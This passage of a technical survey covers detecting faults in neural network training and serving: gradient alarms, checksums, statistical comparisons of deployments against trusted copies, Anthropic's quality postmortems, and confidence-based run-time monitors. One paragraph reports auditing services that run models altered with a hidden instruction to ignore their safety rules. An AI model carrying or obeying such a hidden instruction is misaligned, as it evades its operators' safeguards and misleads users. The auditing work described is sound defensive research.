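Here, $\mu$ is the average change in $R_t$ early in training, $\Delta G_t$ is the increase in the size of the gradient since the previous step, and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. The researchers chose $\alpha = 0.05$. If the gradient grows by 1, the update size has to jump by more than 20 times its average change to trigger an alarm. If the gradient grows by 100, twice the average is enough. If the gradient doesn't grow, this rule never raises an alarm. The detector separately flags infinite and NaN gradients.

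After an alarm, the system repeats the training step. If the result is the same, the alarm was false. Altenbernd and colleagues tested this by injecting faults about once every 100 steps, each lasting up to five steps.

| Model size | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
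| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Monitoring added about 1% to the training time and raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs. However, the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose bits and kernels where faults had a large effect, and they switched the fault off while repeating a step, whereas a defective chip could make the same error again.

### Faults that barely affect the loss

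A language model uses values called *queries* and *keys* to determine how much attention to pay to each earlier token. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that faults in the calculation of these values hardly changed the loss at first but caused some of the largest differences at the end of training. Faults in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger jumps in the loss that faded as training continued.

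Their system protects different parts of the training step in different ways:

- It calculates the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. The comparison is exact, so it needs no tolerance.
- In a few layers, it measures how much the signal grows or shrinks, and raises an alarm if one GPU differs too much from the others working on the same step.
- It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards. This detects nothing but makes many bit flips less harmful.

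The multiplication helps because small numbers have more zeros in their exponents. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the bfloat16 exponent code 01101011. Flipping the fourth bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After multiplication by 2¹⁵, the code is 01111010, so flipping the same bit divides the gradient by 65,536, which does much less damage than multiplying it by that amount.

Xia and colleagues trained two models, each with about a billion weights or fewer, and injected a fault in every training step. When each fault corrupted 10 values, the unprotected models' final losses were about 0.02 higher than those of fault-free runs, while the protected models' losses were within 0.00004 of them. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, training broke down without protection, but with protection the final losses were about 0.0006 too high. Protection lengthened training by 1.7% for one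 model and 6.8% for the other.

They also tested the method of Altenbernd and colleagues, which removed only about 40% of the excess loss from the 10-value faults and slowed fault-free training by 11–12%, compared with the 1% that its developers had measured. The two teams used different faults and set-ups, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better in general.

### Which missed faults matter

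Xia and colleagues measured how the tolerance of their signal-size check affected its results. On a version of Llama 3.2, the check with the tightest tolerance caught all 48 of the 10-value faults in a test but raised false alarms on 16.5% of healthy steps. A tolerance 2.5 times as large eliminated the false alarms in that test but caught only 17 of the 48 faults. On the other model, the check caught only 7 of 48 faults with the tight tolerance, and loosening it eliminated the false alarms without losing any detections.

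In the full training runs with 10-value faults, the system missed nearly 60% of the faults in the forward pass. The final losses were almost identical to those of fault-free training, so the missed faults did little lasting harm. Altenbernd and colleagues also found that flips in the sign and mantissa had no noticeable effect on the final loss in their first experiment, which covered all bit positions. These results are reassuring because checksums often miss small changes to a number's digits. A flip in the lowest exponent bit is more worrying because it doubles or halves a value and can still pass the check.

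The rounding faults in Chen's experiment are harder to judge. In the earlier comparison of two healthy kernels, differences of one spacing changed every complete text, so a rounding fault can change the output too. A changed output isn't necessarily worse, but cutting off digits moves values towards zero every time, in every layer that uses the faulty kernel, and these small errors could add up. Chen injected the faults into one layer at a time and did not measure their effect on the model's answers. Engineers would have to compare many complete outputs to find out whether the faults make a model less accurate.

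## Testing many outputs statistically

Comparing many outputs can reveal a fault even when each output looks plausible by itself. In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs made the answers of Anthropic's Claude models worse, and it took the company weeks to find them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what happened:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
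- On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty configuration to servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question.
- In the same week, new sampling code triggered a hidden bug in the compiler for those chips. A fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens sometimes dropped the most probable one.

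Karvonen and colleagues merge the last two bugs in their summary, but by Anthropic's account the stray characters came from the faulty configuration.

Unlike the stray characters, a missing top token usually isn't visible to the person who receives the output. In the earlier example, a healthy model produced "stop" 73% of the time and "yield" 27%. If a bug removes "stop", the model outputs "yield", which a healthy run could also have produced, so the error shows only in how often "yield" appears.

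Anthropic writes that its evaluations did not capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. User reports were also hard to interpret. At first they looked like the usual variation in feedback, and later the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. Routing was "sticky", so if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, while other users noticed nothing. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations they could read.

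The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behavior could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had masked the bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

### Faults outside the model

A service can also get worse while the model and the servers that run it are working correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a second wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

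- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding tool, Claude Code, to make it faster.
- On 26 March, it released a change that deleted old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on deleting reasoning at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages, which made its coding worse.

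Whether these are faults depends on what the item includes. If the item is the network with the code and chips that run it, none of them is a fault. If it is the whole of Claude Code, the deletion bug is a fault, but the other two changes did what their designers intended, so the problem there was in the specification. A test that gave the model and a trusted copy the same input and compared their outputs would have found nothing wrong in any of the three cases.

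The deletion bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. The length limit also passed several weeks of testing. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points, a few thousand questions would normally be enough to detect it, so the earlier tests probably had the wrong questions rather than too few.

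### How many outputs a test needs

For the routing error, the number of outputs was a serious obstacle. Suppose engineers compare a group of outputs from a healthy system with a group from a suspect one and count the wrong answers in each. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two systems are equally good (the significance level), and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). If the true error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

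$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

outputs. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The top of the fraction measures how much the counts vary by chance, and the bottom is the square of the difference the engineers want to detect. For a rise from 10% to 11%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0979) / 0.0001, or about 15,000 outputs per group.

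A fault that affects only some requests changes the overall error rate much less than one that affects all of them. In the table, the fault doubles the error rate of the affected requests from 10% to 20%. These rates are hypothetical because Anthropic did not publish error rates for the misrouted requests.

| Share of requests affected | Overall error rate | Outputs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
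| 100% | 20% | 200 |
| 16% | 11.6% | 5,900 |
| 10% | 11% | 15,000 |
| 0.8% | 10.08% | 2.2 million |

When the share of affected outputs falls by a factor of 20, from 16% to 0.8%, the number of outputs needed to detect the fault rises by a factor of nearly 400, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the difference being measured. No ordinary benchmark would have been large enough to detect the routing error at its original rate.

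Grouping the outputs differently can help a lot. The misrouted requests all went to one type of server. Under the same assumption, engineers who tested short requests on each type of server separately would have needed about 200 outputs per group, because every short request on the wrong servers was affected. But engineers have to think of the right grouping in advance, and each additional group adds another chance of a false alarm.

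### Asking both systems the same questions

The formula assumes that the two groups are independent. If both systems answer the same questions, engineers can instead look only at the *flips*, the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies a test of this kind that McNemar published in 1947. If the systems are equally accurate, a flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Suppose there are 100 flips, and the second system is the wrong one in 60 of them. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses only 2.8% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that the second system is worse.

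The number of questions needed depends on the flip rate $f$ and the drop in accuracy $\delta$. With the same significance and power as before, the variance that Kübler and colleagues derive leads to

$$n \approx 7.85 \, \frac{f}{\delta^2}$$

If 3% of answers flip and accuracy falls by one percentage point, about 2,400 questions are enough to detect the drop with a paired test, compared with 15,000 outputs per group with the unpaired test. Detecting the fault that doubles errors in 0.8% of requests would still take about 370,000 questions, and the benchmarks that Kübler and colleagues used have only 25,282 in total.

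Pairing helps only because the two systems usually agree. If each system were independently wrong on 10% of questions, one would be right and the other wrong on 18% of them, and the paired test would need about as many questions as the unpaired one. Random sampling makes the systems disagree more often, so the test works best with greedy decoding or a shared seed.

Some flips occur even without a fault. Kübler and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model again with the same command, and 1.3% of its answers flipped. Using another inference engine, another type of GPU or a different number of GPUs flipped 2.4–2.8% of answers. The test correctly raised no alarm in any of these cases, because the flips went both ways about equally. They also tried *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Two 8-bit versions flipped 8.7% and 9.0% of answers,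 so counting flips alone would not have separated them. The first lost no accuracy, but the second lost 0.8 percentage points, which the test detected easily.

Kübler and colleagues report that they can detect a drop of 0.3 percentage points, but this result is weaker than it sounds because they combined the benchmarks in three ways and counted a drop as significant if any of the three probabilities was below 5%. This could allow a false alarm rate of up to 15%. For the 0.3-point drop, the probabilities were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%.

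The test also helped find what looks like a real fault. A 4-bit version of a 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 18% when run on the inference engine vLLM, while the original scored 57%. A spot check on a different engine showed a much smaller drop, which suggests a bug in vLLM, since quantization alone would have affected both engines similarly.

Engineers can shorten these tests by leaving out questions whose results never flip between right and wrong. Kübler and colleagues ran one benchmark of about 12,000 questions ten times with some random sampling, and the model answered 5,604 of them either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. The remaining questions accounted for 86–89% of the flips that two quantized versions caused.

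### Comparing outputs with those of a trusted copy

All of these tests need questions with known answers. Engineers can avoid this requirement by checking whether the suspect system produces the same mix of outputs as a trusted copy. The copy makes the same ordinary mistakes equally often, so those mistakes don't count as evidence of a fault.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for customers who pay a company to run an openly available model and want to know whether they are getting the model they asked for. It works like this:

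1. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy, with random sampling switched on.
2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both texts have the same token or character.
3. It calculates the average similarity within the service's answers, within the copy's answers, and between the two groups.
4. It adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third.
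5. It shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and repeats the calculation. If few of the shuffled results are as large as the real one, the two systems probably differ.

For example, suppose two answers from the same system match at 30 of 50 positions on average, while two answers from different systems match at 26. The result is then 30 + 30 − 2 × 26 = 8. It would be close to zero if the two systems were identical.

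With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each system, the test had a median power of 77% against quantized models and models that hide a watermark in their text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services running four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven produced different outputs from the published models, and some of those differed as much as a different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

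A difference isn't necessarily a fault, because a company may have quantized the model on purpose, and it may not affect the content. A test that counts matches by position is sensitive to formatting, since one missing character at the start shifts all the others. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that this test flagged one service every time because the service left out the space at the beginning of each answer. Restoring the space reduced the detection rate to 21%.

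Their own test requires only one answer per prompt from the service, but 100 from the trusted copy. The copy gives each answer a score based on how high its tokens rank among the copy's own predictions. The program then checks where the service's answer falls among the 100 others. If its score is higher than 37 of them, its rank is 0.37, with ties broken at random. When the two systems are the same, every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For $n$ prompts, the program sorts the ranks from smallest to largest and compares them with evenly spaced values:

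$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(r_{(i)} - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

With 100 prompts, the sorted ranks should be close to 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. If they bunch together, $\omega^2$ becomes large. Ranks put easy and difficult prompts on the same scale. A simpler test that pooled raw scores from all prompts was usually less sensitive.

Zhu and colleagues had a changed model answer between 0% and 100% of requests and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was 39–64% for three models with 4-bit weights and 86–90% for models with a hidden instruction to ignore their safety rules. For 8-bit versions of two of the models, it was only 5%, the same as the false alarm rate.

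Rare faults are a problem here too. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a test with 100 prompts has a 45% chance of including no affected requests.

### Watching the probabilities

A sampled token gives less information than the probabilities it was drawn from, which some companies let customers see. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These logarithms vary slightly between requests because of batching and rounding, so the researchers average them over several requests and check whether the averages have shifted.

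They compared methods by their *AUC*, which is the probability that a changed system gets a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. On 290 slightly altered models, their method had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for model equality testing. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 instead of $146.

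Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The method cannot show whether a change was a fault, a deliberate update or a move to different hardware. When they asked some of the companies about the changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

A one-token test also covers very little of what a model does, so it would miss a fault that affects only long inputs or later parts of an answer. It also can't detect a fault that was there from the beginning, because it compares a service with its own earlier outputs.

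### Replaying outputs with the same seed

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues published Token-DiFR, which compares a system with a trusted copy one token at a time. It relies on the repeatable noise of Gumbel-max sampling. The steps are:

1. The system under test generates an answer from a known seed.
2. The tester feeds the prompt and the complete answer into a reference run, which computes the logits for every position in one pass. This is usually several times faster than generating the answer. Because the reference run reads the system's own tokens, one early difference doesn't change everything after it.
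3. At each position, the tester adds the regenerated noise to the logits and finds the token $\hat t$ that the reference would have chosen.
4. The tester calculates how far the system's token $t^*$ falls short of it:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

5. The tester limits very large gaps to a maximum value, averages the gaps over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold. The threshold comes from the same measurements on deployments that the tester knows to be healthy.

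In the earlier example, the totals after adding the noise were 1.7 for "stop" and 1.9 for "yield". The gap is zero if the system reported "yield" and 0.2 if it reported "stop". If the totals had been 1.700 and 1.701, rounding could easily have reversed the choice, but the gap would have been only 0.001. Averaging the gaps therefore gives little weight to harmless near-ties.

This test should detect the dropped-token bug at Anthropic. Whenever the noise favoured the most probable token and the bug removed it, the reference run would choose a different token from the system, often with a large gap. However, Karvonen and colleagues did not test this bug, and Anthropic did not say how often it occurred.

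They report that over 98% of tokens match between a healthy system and the reference, but a faulty system also matches on most tokens. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, a healthy deployment differed from the reference on less than 1% of tokens, and a version with 4-bit weights differed on about 8%. A mismatch on any one token is therefore roughly ten times as likely with the 4-bit weights. This makes a single mismatch much stronger evidence of a fault than a wrong answer from an image classifier, but still too weak to show by itself that the system is faulty.

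Evidence accumulates over many tokens. The table shows the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. The "8-bit cache" column refers to the keys and values that the model stores for earlier tokens and reuses for later ones.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
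| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | >0.999 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 1.00 | >0.999 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The strong result for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens used tokens drawn at random from many answers. Tokens from a single answer have more in common, so 300 of them may be weaker evidence. The AUC also covers all thresholds, including ones with too many false alarms to be practical. A stricter version, which counts only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1%, was 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.00 only at 1,000 tokens.

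### Bugs that affect one token in a hundred

Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug that made the sampling program ignore the probabilities for 1% of tokens and pick at random among the top 2 or the top 32 candidates. Token-DiFR detected both versions in the Llama model with fairly small batches, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B it could not distinguish the top-2 version from healthy variation. A random choice between the two best tokens often gives the token a healthy system would have chosen, and the test averages the few large gaps with thousands of zeros.

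The researchers solved this by setting all but the largest 0.01% of gaps to zero before averaging, which raised the AUC to 1.0 with 10,000 tokens. The best setting depends on the fault. Capping the gaps at a low value makes a small, steady change such as quantization easier to detect, while rare bugs show up mainly in the largest gaps. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend running several versions of the test in parallel, which takes little compute once the logits are available. Testers would need a stricter threshold for each version to keep the total number of false alarms down.

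They also developed Activation-DiFR, which compares the values inside the network. For each token, both the system and the reference run compress thousands of internal values into a short fingerprint by multiplying them by a random matrix. The distance between the two fingerprints reveals differences even when the tokens match. This method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and it doesn't need a shared seed. But the system has to record the fingerprints while it runs, and they cover only the calculation of the logits. If the logits are correct and the sampling program then drops the best token, as in Anthropic's compiler bug, the fingerprints don't show the error.

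### What counts as a healthy difference

Token-DiFR works best when the reference run uses the same type of chip and the same software as the system under test. Under those conditions, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault in the table in all three models. A healthy deployment of Qwen3-30B-A3B matched the reference on about 99.9% of tokens when both used the same set-up, about 97% when the deployment ran on an older type of GPU, and about 95% when it used a different inference engine.

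If the tester accepts all of these deployments as healthy, the threshold has to be higher. Once the healthy group included both types of GPU, the test with ordinary averaging could no longer reliably detect the wrong temperature or the top-2 bug. Adding the other engine made the 8-bit cache hard to detect as well. Karvonen and colleagues left that engine out of their main results because its differences were about as large as those from the 8-bit cache. This choice is reasonable, but it is a decision about the specification, and someone who considers the engine acceptable would have to use a less sensitive test.

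Researchers also checked five commercial services running the same Llama model. They tested at temperature zero, which requires no shared seed, so they did not need the companies' help. A similar complication arose because two of the services with high scores were using an older conversation format with a different system prompt. This probably explains much of the difference in scores, and it is not evidence about whether the services' chips or software were faulty.

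Strict control of the hardware and software can make a threshold unnecessary. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system with fixed seeds and deterministic software. In 10,000 runs on two separate machines with the same type of GPU, the logits and tokens matched exactly. Between two generations of GPU, the logits differed by about one part in ten million, so the developers recommend a separate group of reference machines for each type of chip.

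### Rare, brief and shared faults

All of these tests assess a deployment, meaning a model on particular servers over a particular period. Karvonen and colleagues note that when Token-DiFR needs 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, it verifies the batch as a whole, not each answer in it. A flipped bit may still corrupt an answer a minute after a deployment passes. Most answers from a deployment that fails may also be fine. When the routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, the other 99.2% still went to the right servers.

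A test that covers a long period can easily miss a brief fault. Suppose a fault affects 16% of requests for only one hour, which is about 0.1% of requests over a week. If it doubles a 10% error rate on those requests, detecting it within that hour takes about 5,900 outputs per group, but detecting it in the weekly average takes more than 150 million. Testing every hour avoids this problem, but with a 5% false alarm rate, a healthy system would trigger about eight false alarms a week. Engineers can lower that rate, but they will then need more outputs or miss smaller faults. In their hourly monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

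The trusted copy can also have the same fault as the system under test. If both load the same outdated weights file, their outputs match and the system passes every test in this section. A compiler bug can also affect both copies, particularly if they run on the same type of chip with the same software, the arrangement that makes Token-DiFR most sensitive. Anthropic's engineers found that the code that triggered their compiler bug gave correct results on ordinary processors (CPUs). A reference run on a CPU could therefore have exposed the bug, but its rounding would differ more from a TPU's, so the engineers would probably have needed a higher threshold and might have missed smaller faults.

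## Judging a single output by the model's confidence

A statistical test can pass or fail a whole deployment, but a car also needs a way to check whether its network's output for the current frame is reliable. Engineers can add a run-time monitor, a program that uses no correct answer for comparison and estimates how likely that output is to be wrong. If the risk is too high, the system ignores the output or takes a safety measure such as slowing down.

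### Confidence scores and calibration

The simplest monitor uses probabilities that the network already produces. An image classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the *softmax* function, the formula that language models use at temperature 1. If the logits are 5 for "stop", 3 for "yield" and 1 for "no entry", the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. The network's confidence is the largest probability, here about 87%.

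A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the network is right, so that 80% of the outputs with a confidence of 80% are correct. Classifiers tend to be overconfident. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) explains that the training labels give the correct class a probability of 100% and every other class 0%, which pushes the network towards extreme scores. Engineers can correct for this by dividing the logits by a temperature that they choose using labelled images. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in the example from 87% to 67%, but "Stop" still has the highest score, so the network's answer stays the same.

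Calibration also holds only on average. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) illustrates predictions that are perfectly calibrated overall but not for particular inputs. Suppose a sign-reading network reports 90% confidence for every image, and one image in six shows snow. If it is right on 98% of the clear images and 50% of the snowy ones, it is right on 90% overall, so its confidence is calibrated even though half of its outputs on snowy images are wrong.

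Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that engineers don't necessarily need a realistic probability. They can choose a threshold for raising an alarm and measure how many wrong outputs it catches.

### Abstaining on difficult inputs

Two numbers describe a system that can decline to answer: its *coverage*, which is the share of inputs it answers, and its error rate on those inputs. Neither number means much alone, since a system can easily have a low error rate if it answers almost nothing.

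Aldomà, Brando and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, tested abstention on 12,630 images of German road signs. Their system, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, has three small classifiers, each with its own monitor:

1. The first monitor, itself a neural network, estimates from the image whether model 1 will classify it correctly. If the score is above 0.9, model 1 answers.
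2. Otherwise the image goes to the second monitor, which decides in the same way whether model 2 should answer. Model 2 learned from training images that the first monitor had rejected.
3. The third monitor and model 3 handle what remains. If this monitor also rejects the image, the system abstains.

Model 1 alone answered every image and was right on 62.5% and wrong on 37.5%. The full system was right on 64.1%, was wrong on 7.9%, and abstained on 28.0%.

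| | Images received | Right answers | Wrong answers | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 with monitor | 12,630 | 6,658 | 700 | 9.5% |
| Model 2 with monitor | 5,272 | 1,148 | 161 | 12.3% |
| Model 3 with monitor | 3,963 | 288 | 142 | 33.0% |
| Full system | 12,630 | 8,094 | 1,003 | 11.0% |

The system abstained on most of the images that the single model got wrong, but nearly one in nine of its answers was still wrong. Most of the improvement came from the first monitor. If the system had abstained on everything this monitor rejected, its coverage would have been 58% and its error rate 9.5%. The other two models raised coverage to 72% and the error rate to 11.0%.

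The third model's results also show the problem with average calibration. It answered only when its monitor's score was above 0.9, yet a third of its answers were wrong. This is probably because the monitor learned from all the training images, but in use it receives only the difficult images that the other monitors have rejected.

Abstaining also had a drawback, since at least one of the three models would have given the right answer on 1,486 of the 3,533 rejected images. When the researchers switched off the third monitor and made model 3 answer all the remaining images, accuracy rose to 67.3%, but most of its answers on the previously rejected images were wrong.

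These classifiers were deliberately tiny, and the monitors were larger than the models they judged. The ResNet101 model that Laskar and colleagues tested misclassified only 1.45% of German traffic signs without abstaining on any. The Barcelona experiment shows that a monitor can detect many of a weak model's mistakes, but a good model makes fewer mistakes, and they may be harder to detect.

### Measuring how much repeated answers vary

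A monitor can also run the model several times and measure how much the answers differ. For image networks, the variation can come from dropout or from separately trained copies. For language models, a common measure is *semantic entropy*:

1. The model answers the same question several times with random sampling switched on.
2. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Queens, New York" and "Queens, NY" count as one answer.
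3. It calculates the share $p_i$ of the answers in each group and then the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$.
4. The system abstains if the entropy is above a threshold.

If ten answers form groups of six, three and one, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten mean the same thing, it is zero. The method depends on the randomness that makes fault detection difficult, because a deterministic model would always score zero.

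Another approach is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal values whether its answer will be correct. A probe needs labelled examples but works without repeated answers to the same question.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared semantic entropy with the probe on four language models with about 3 to 8 billion weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.75–0.88 and the probe had an AUC of 0.75–0.89. AUC here is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a right one. Semantic entropy did better on two models, the probe did better on one, and they tied on the fourth.

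An AUC of 0.88 may still not be good enough if the system has to meet a strict error limit. Many of one model's answers had almost zero entropy, and some of those were wrong. Suppose 40% of a model's answers have zero entropy and 20% of those are wrong. Any threshold that lets the system answer any questions will accept all of these answers, so the error rate among answered questions can't fall below 20%.

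Phillips and colleagues found such a floor for the model Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. Entropy-based monitors could not reduce the error rate to 15% without rejecting nearly everything. When the researchers tuned the threshold for a stricter target on one set of questions, the error rate on new questions was well above the target. Adding the probe lowered the floor and brought the error rate closer to the target. But on the hardest set of medical questions, the probe did not reliably help semantic entropy meet its targets.

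### Mistakes that the model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these confident mistakes in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took wrong answers from greedy decoding and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called a mistake self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. They then used four models and two sets of questions to test how well several monitors could distinguish each kind of mistake from right answers.

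| Monitor | AUC, mistakes that vary | AUC, mistakes that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's rating of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, tested on the same kind of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

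The low scores for semantic entropy follow almost directly from the definition. A mistake that never varies has an entropy of about zero, while right answers sometimes vary, so the mistake often looks safer than a right answer. The results for probes are more informative, because the definition doesn't imply that a probe will fail. Repeated mistakes were still harder for probes to detect, and the probes' AUC fell to 0.69–0.79 when the training and test questions came from different sets.

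Larger models made far fewer varying mistakes than smaller ones, but about as many repeated mistakes, or slightly more. If newer models follow the same pattern, monitors based on disagreement will detect a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

A second model helps because it often doesn't make the same mistake as the first. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. But models share some mistakes, and in the small image classifiers that Gottschalk and colleagues tested, errors were most correlated where the networks were most certain.

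Altering the input has a similar limit. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that an alteration can change a classifier's answer only if it changes the logits enough to close the gap between the top two. Let $\gamma$ be that gap, $\hat y$ the original answer and $\Delta_j$ the change in the logit of class $j$. If the answer changes, then

$$\gamma \le |\Delta_{\hat y}| + \max_{j \ne \hat y} |\Delta_j|$$

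Suppose a network gives a picture of a snow-covered 30 km/h sign a logit of 8 for "80 km/h", 2 for "30 km/h", and less for every other class. If blurring the picture changes each logit by at most 2, the gap of 6 shrinks by at most 4, so the network still answers "80 km/h". The system then counts this agreement as evidence for the answer, even though the same calculation holds whether the original answer is right or wrong.

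### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on ten classes, including aeroplanes and birds but not helicopters, has to assign a picture of a helicopter to one of those ten. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs are designed to reject such pictures. The simplest one checks whether the largest logit is unusually low. ODIN, which needs more computation, changes the picture slightly to raise the network's confidence and runs the network again. The confidence usually rises more for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones, which makes them easier to separate.

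*ProGIP* (Joshi, 2024) reports that two such detectors, used on two image classifiers, accepted between 8% and 39% of unfamiliar images when their thresholds accepted 95% of familiar ones. The detectors also can't be expected to catch every misprediction, because a network can misclassify an ordinary picture of a familiar object.

A monitor may have the same gaps in its training as the network it checks. In the road-sign system, the models and monitors learned from the same images. If those images included no snow-covered signs, a monitor would have no examples of the models misreading them.

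### What hardware faults do to the scores

A fault that changes the answer often leaves an unusual pattern in the logits. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) gives the example of a flipped bit that made a network read a handwritten 5 as a 7. When a healthy network processes a real 7, the digit 6 usually gets the lowest logit. In the faulty run, 6 had one of the highest.

A small second network trained to recognise such patterns caught 91–95% of the faults that changed the answer on five image classifiers, and raised false alarms on 3–12% of the other runs. However, the detector was trained and tested only on images that the healthy classifier got right. One of the classifiers, ResNet50, misclassifies about 19% of ImageNet images without any fault, and these measurements don't show how often the detector would mistake those runs for faulty ones.

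In *Concurrent Classifier Error Detection (CCED) in Large Scale Machine Learning Systems*, Reviriego, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that a similar detector usually worked better when the main model was more accurate. With false alarms on 5% of fault-free runs, it caught 99.4% of the faults that changed the answer in a classifier that was 95% accurate, but only 59.7% in one that was 68% accurate. A good classifier typically gives one class a high probability and the others very low ones, so a disturbance stands out. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because in another test, with 10 classes instead of 100, the detector caught 93.3% of the faults although the classifier was only about 69% accurate.

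After an alarm, their system runs the model again. If the alarm recurs, the system treats it as an ordinary misprediction and ignores it. The researchers considered only transient faults. A corrupted weight that stays in memory would also make the alarm recur, so the system would wrongly ignore the fault.

Detectors designed to flag unfamiliar inputs can also catch faults. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Gavarini, Stucchi and colleagues (2022) injected lasting faults into the weights of a small image classifier and raised an alarm whenever the largest logit was too low. On CIFAR-10, this caught 34% of the faults that changed the classifier's answer with a false alarm rate of 1%, and 73% with a rate of 10%. At 30 frames a second, even the 1% rate would mean a false alarm every few seconds. Some of these alarms would still be useful, because they would correctly warn of mistakes the network makes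 without any fault.

### Scores too extreme for a healthy run

Some faults are much easier to catch because they produce internal values far outside the normal range. Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, found such values in about 98.6% of the wrong answers caused by faults in the same type of classifier. The remaining faults changed the answer only when the top two logits were already close. This fits the inequality above, which applies whether a blurred picture or a damaged chip changes the logits.

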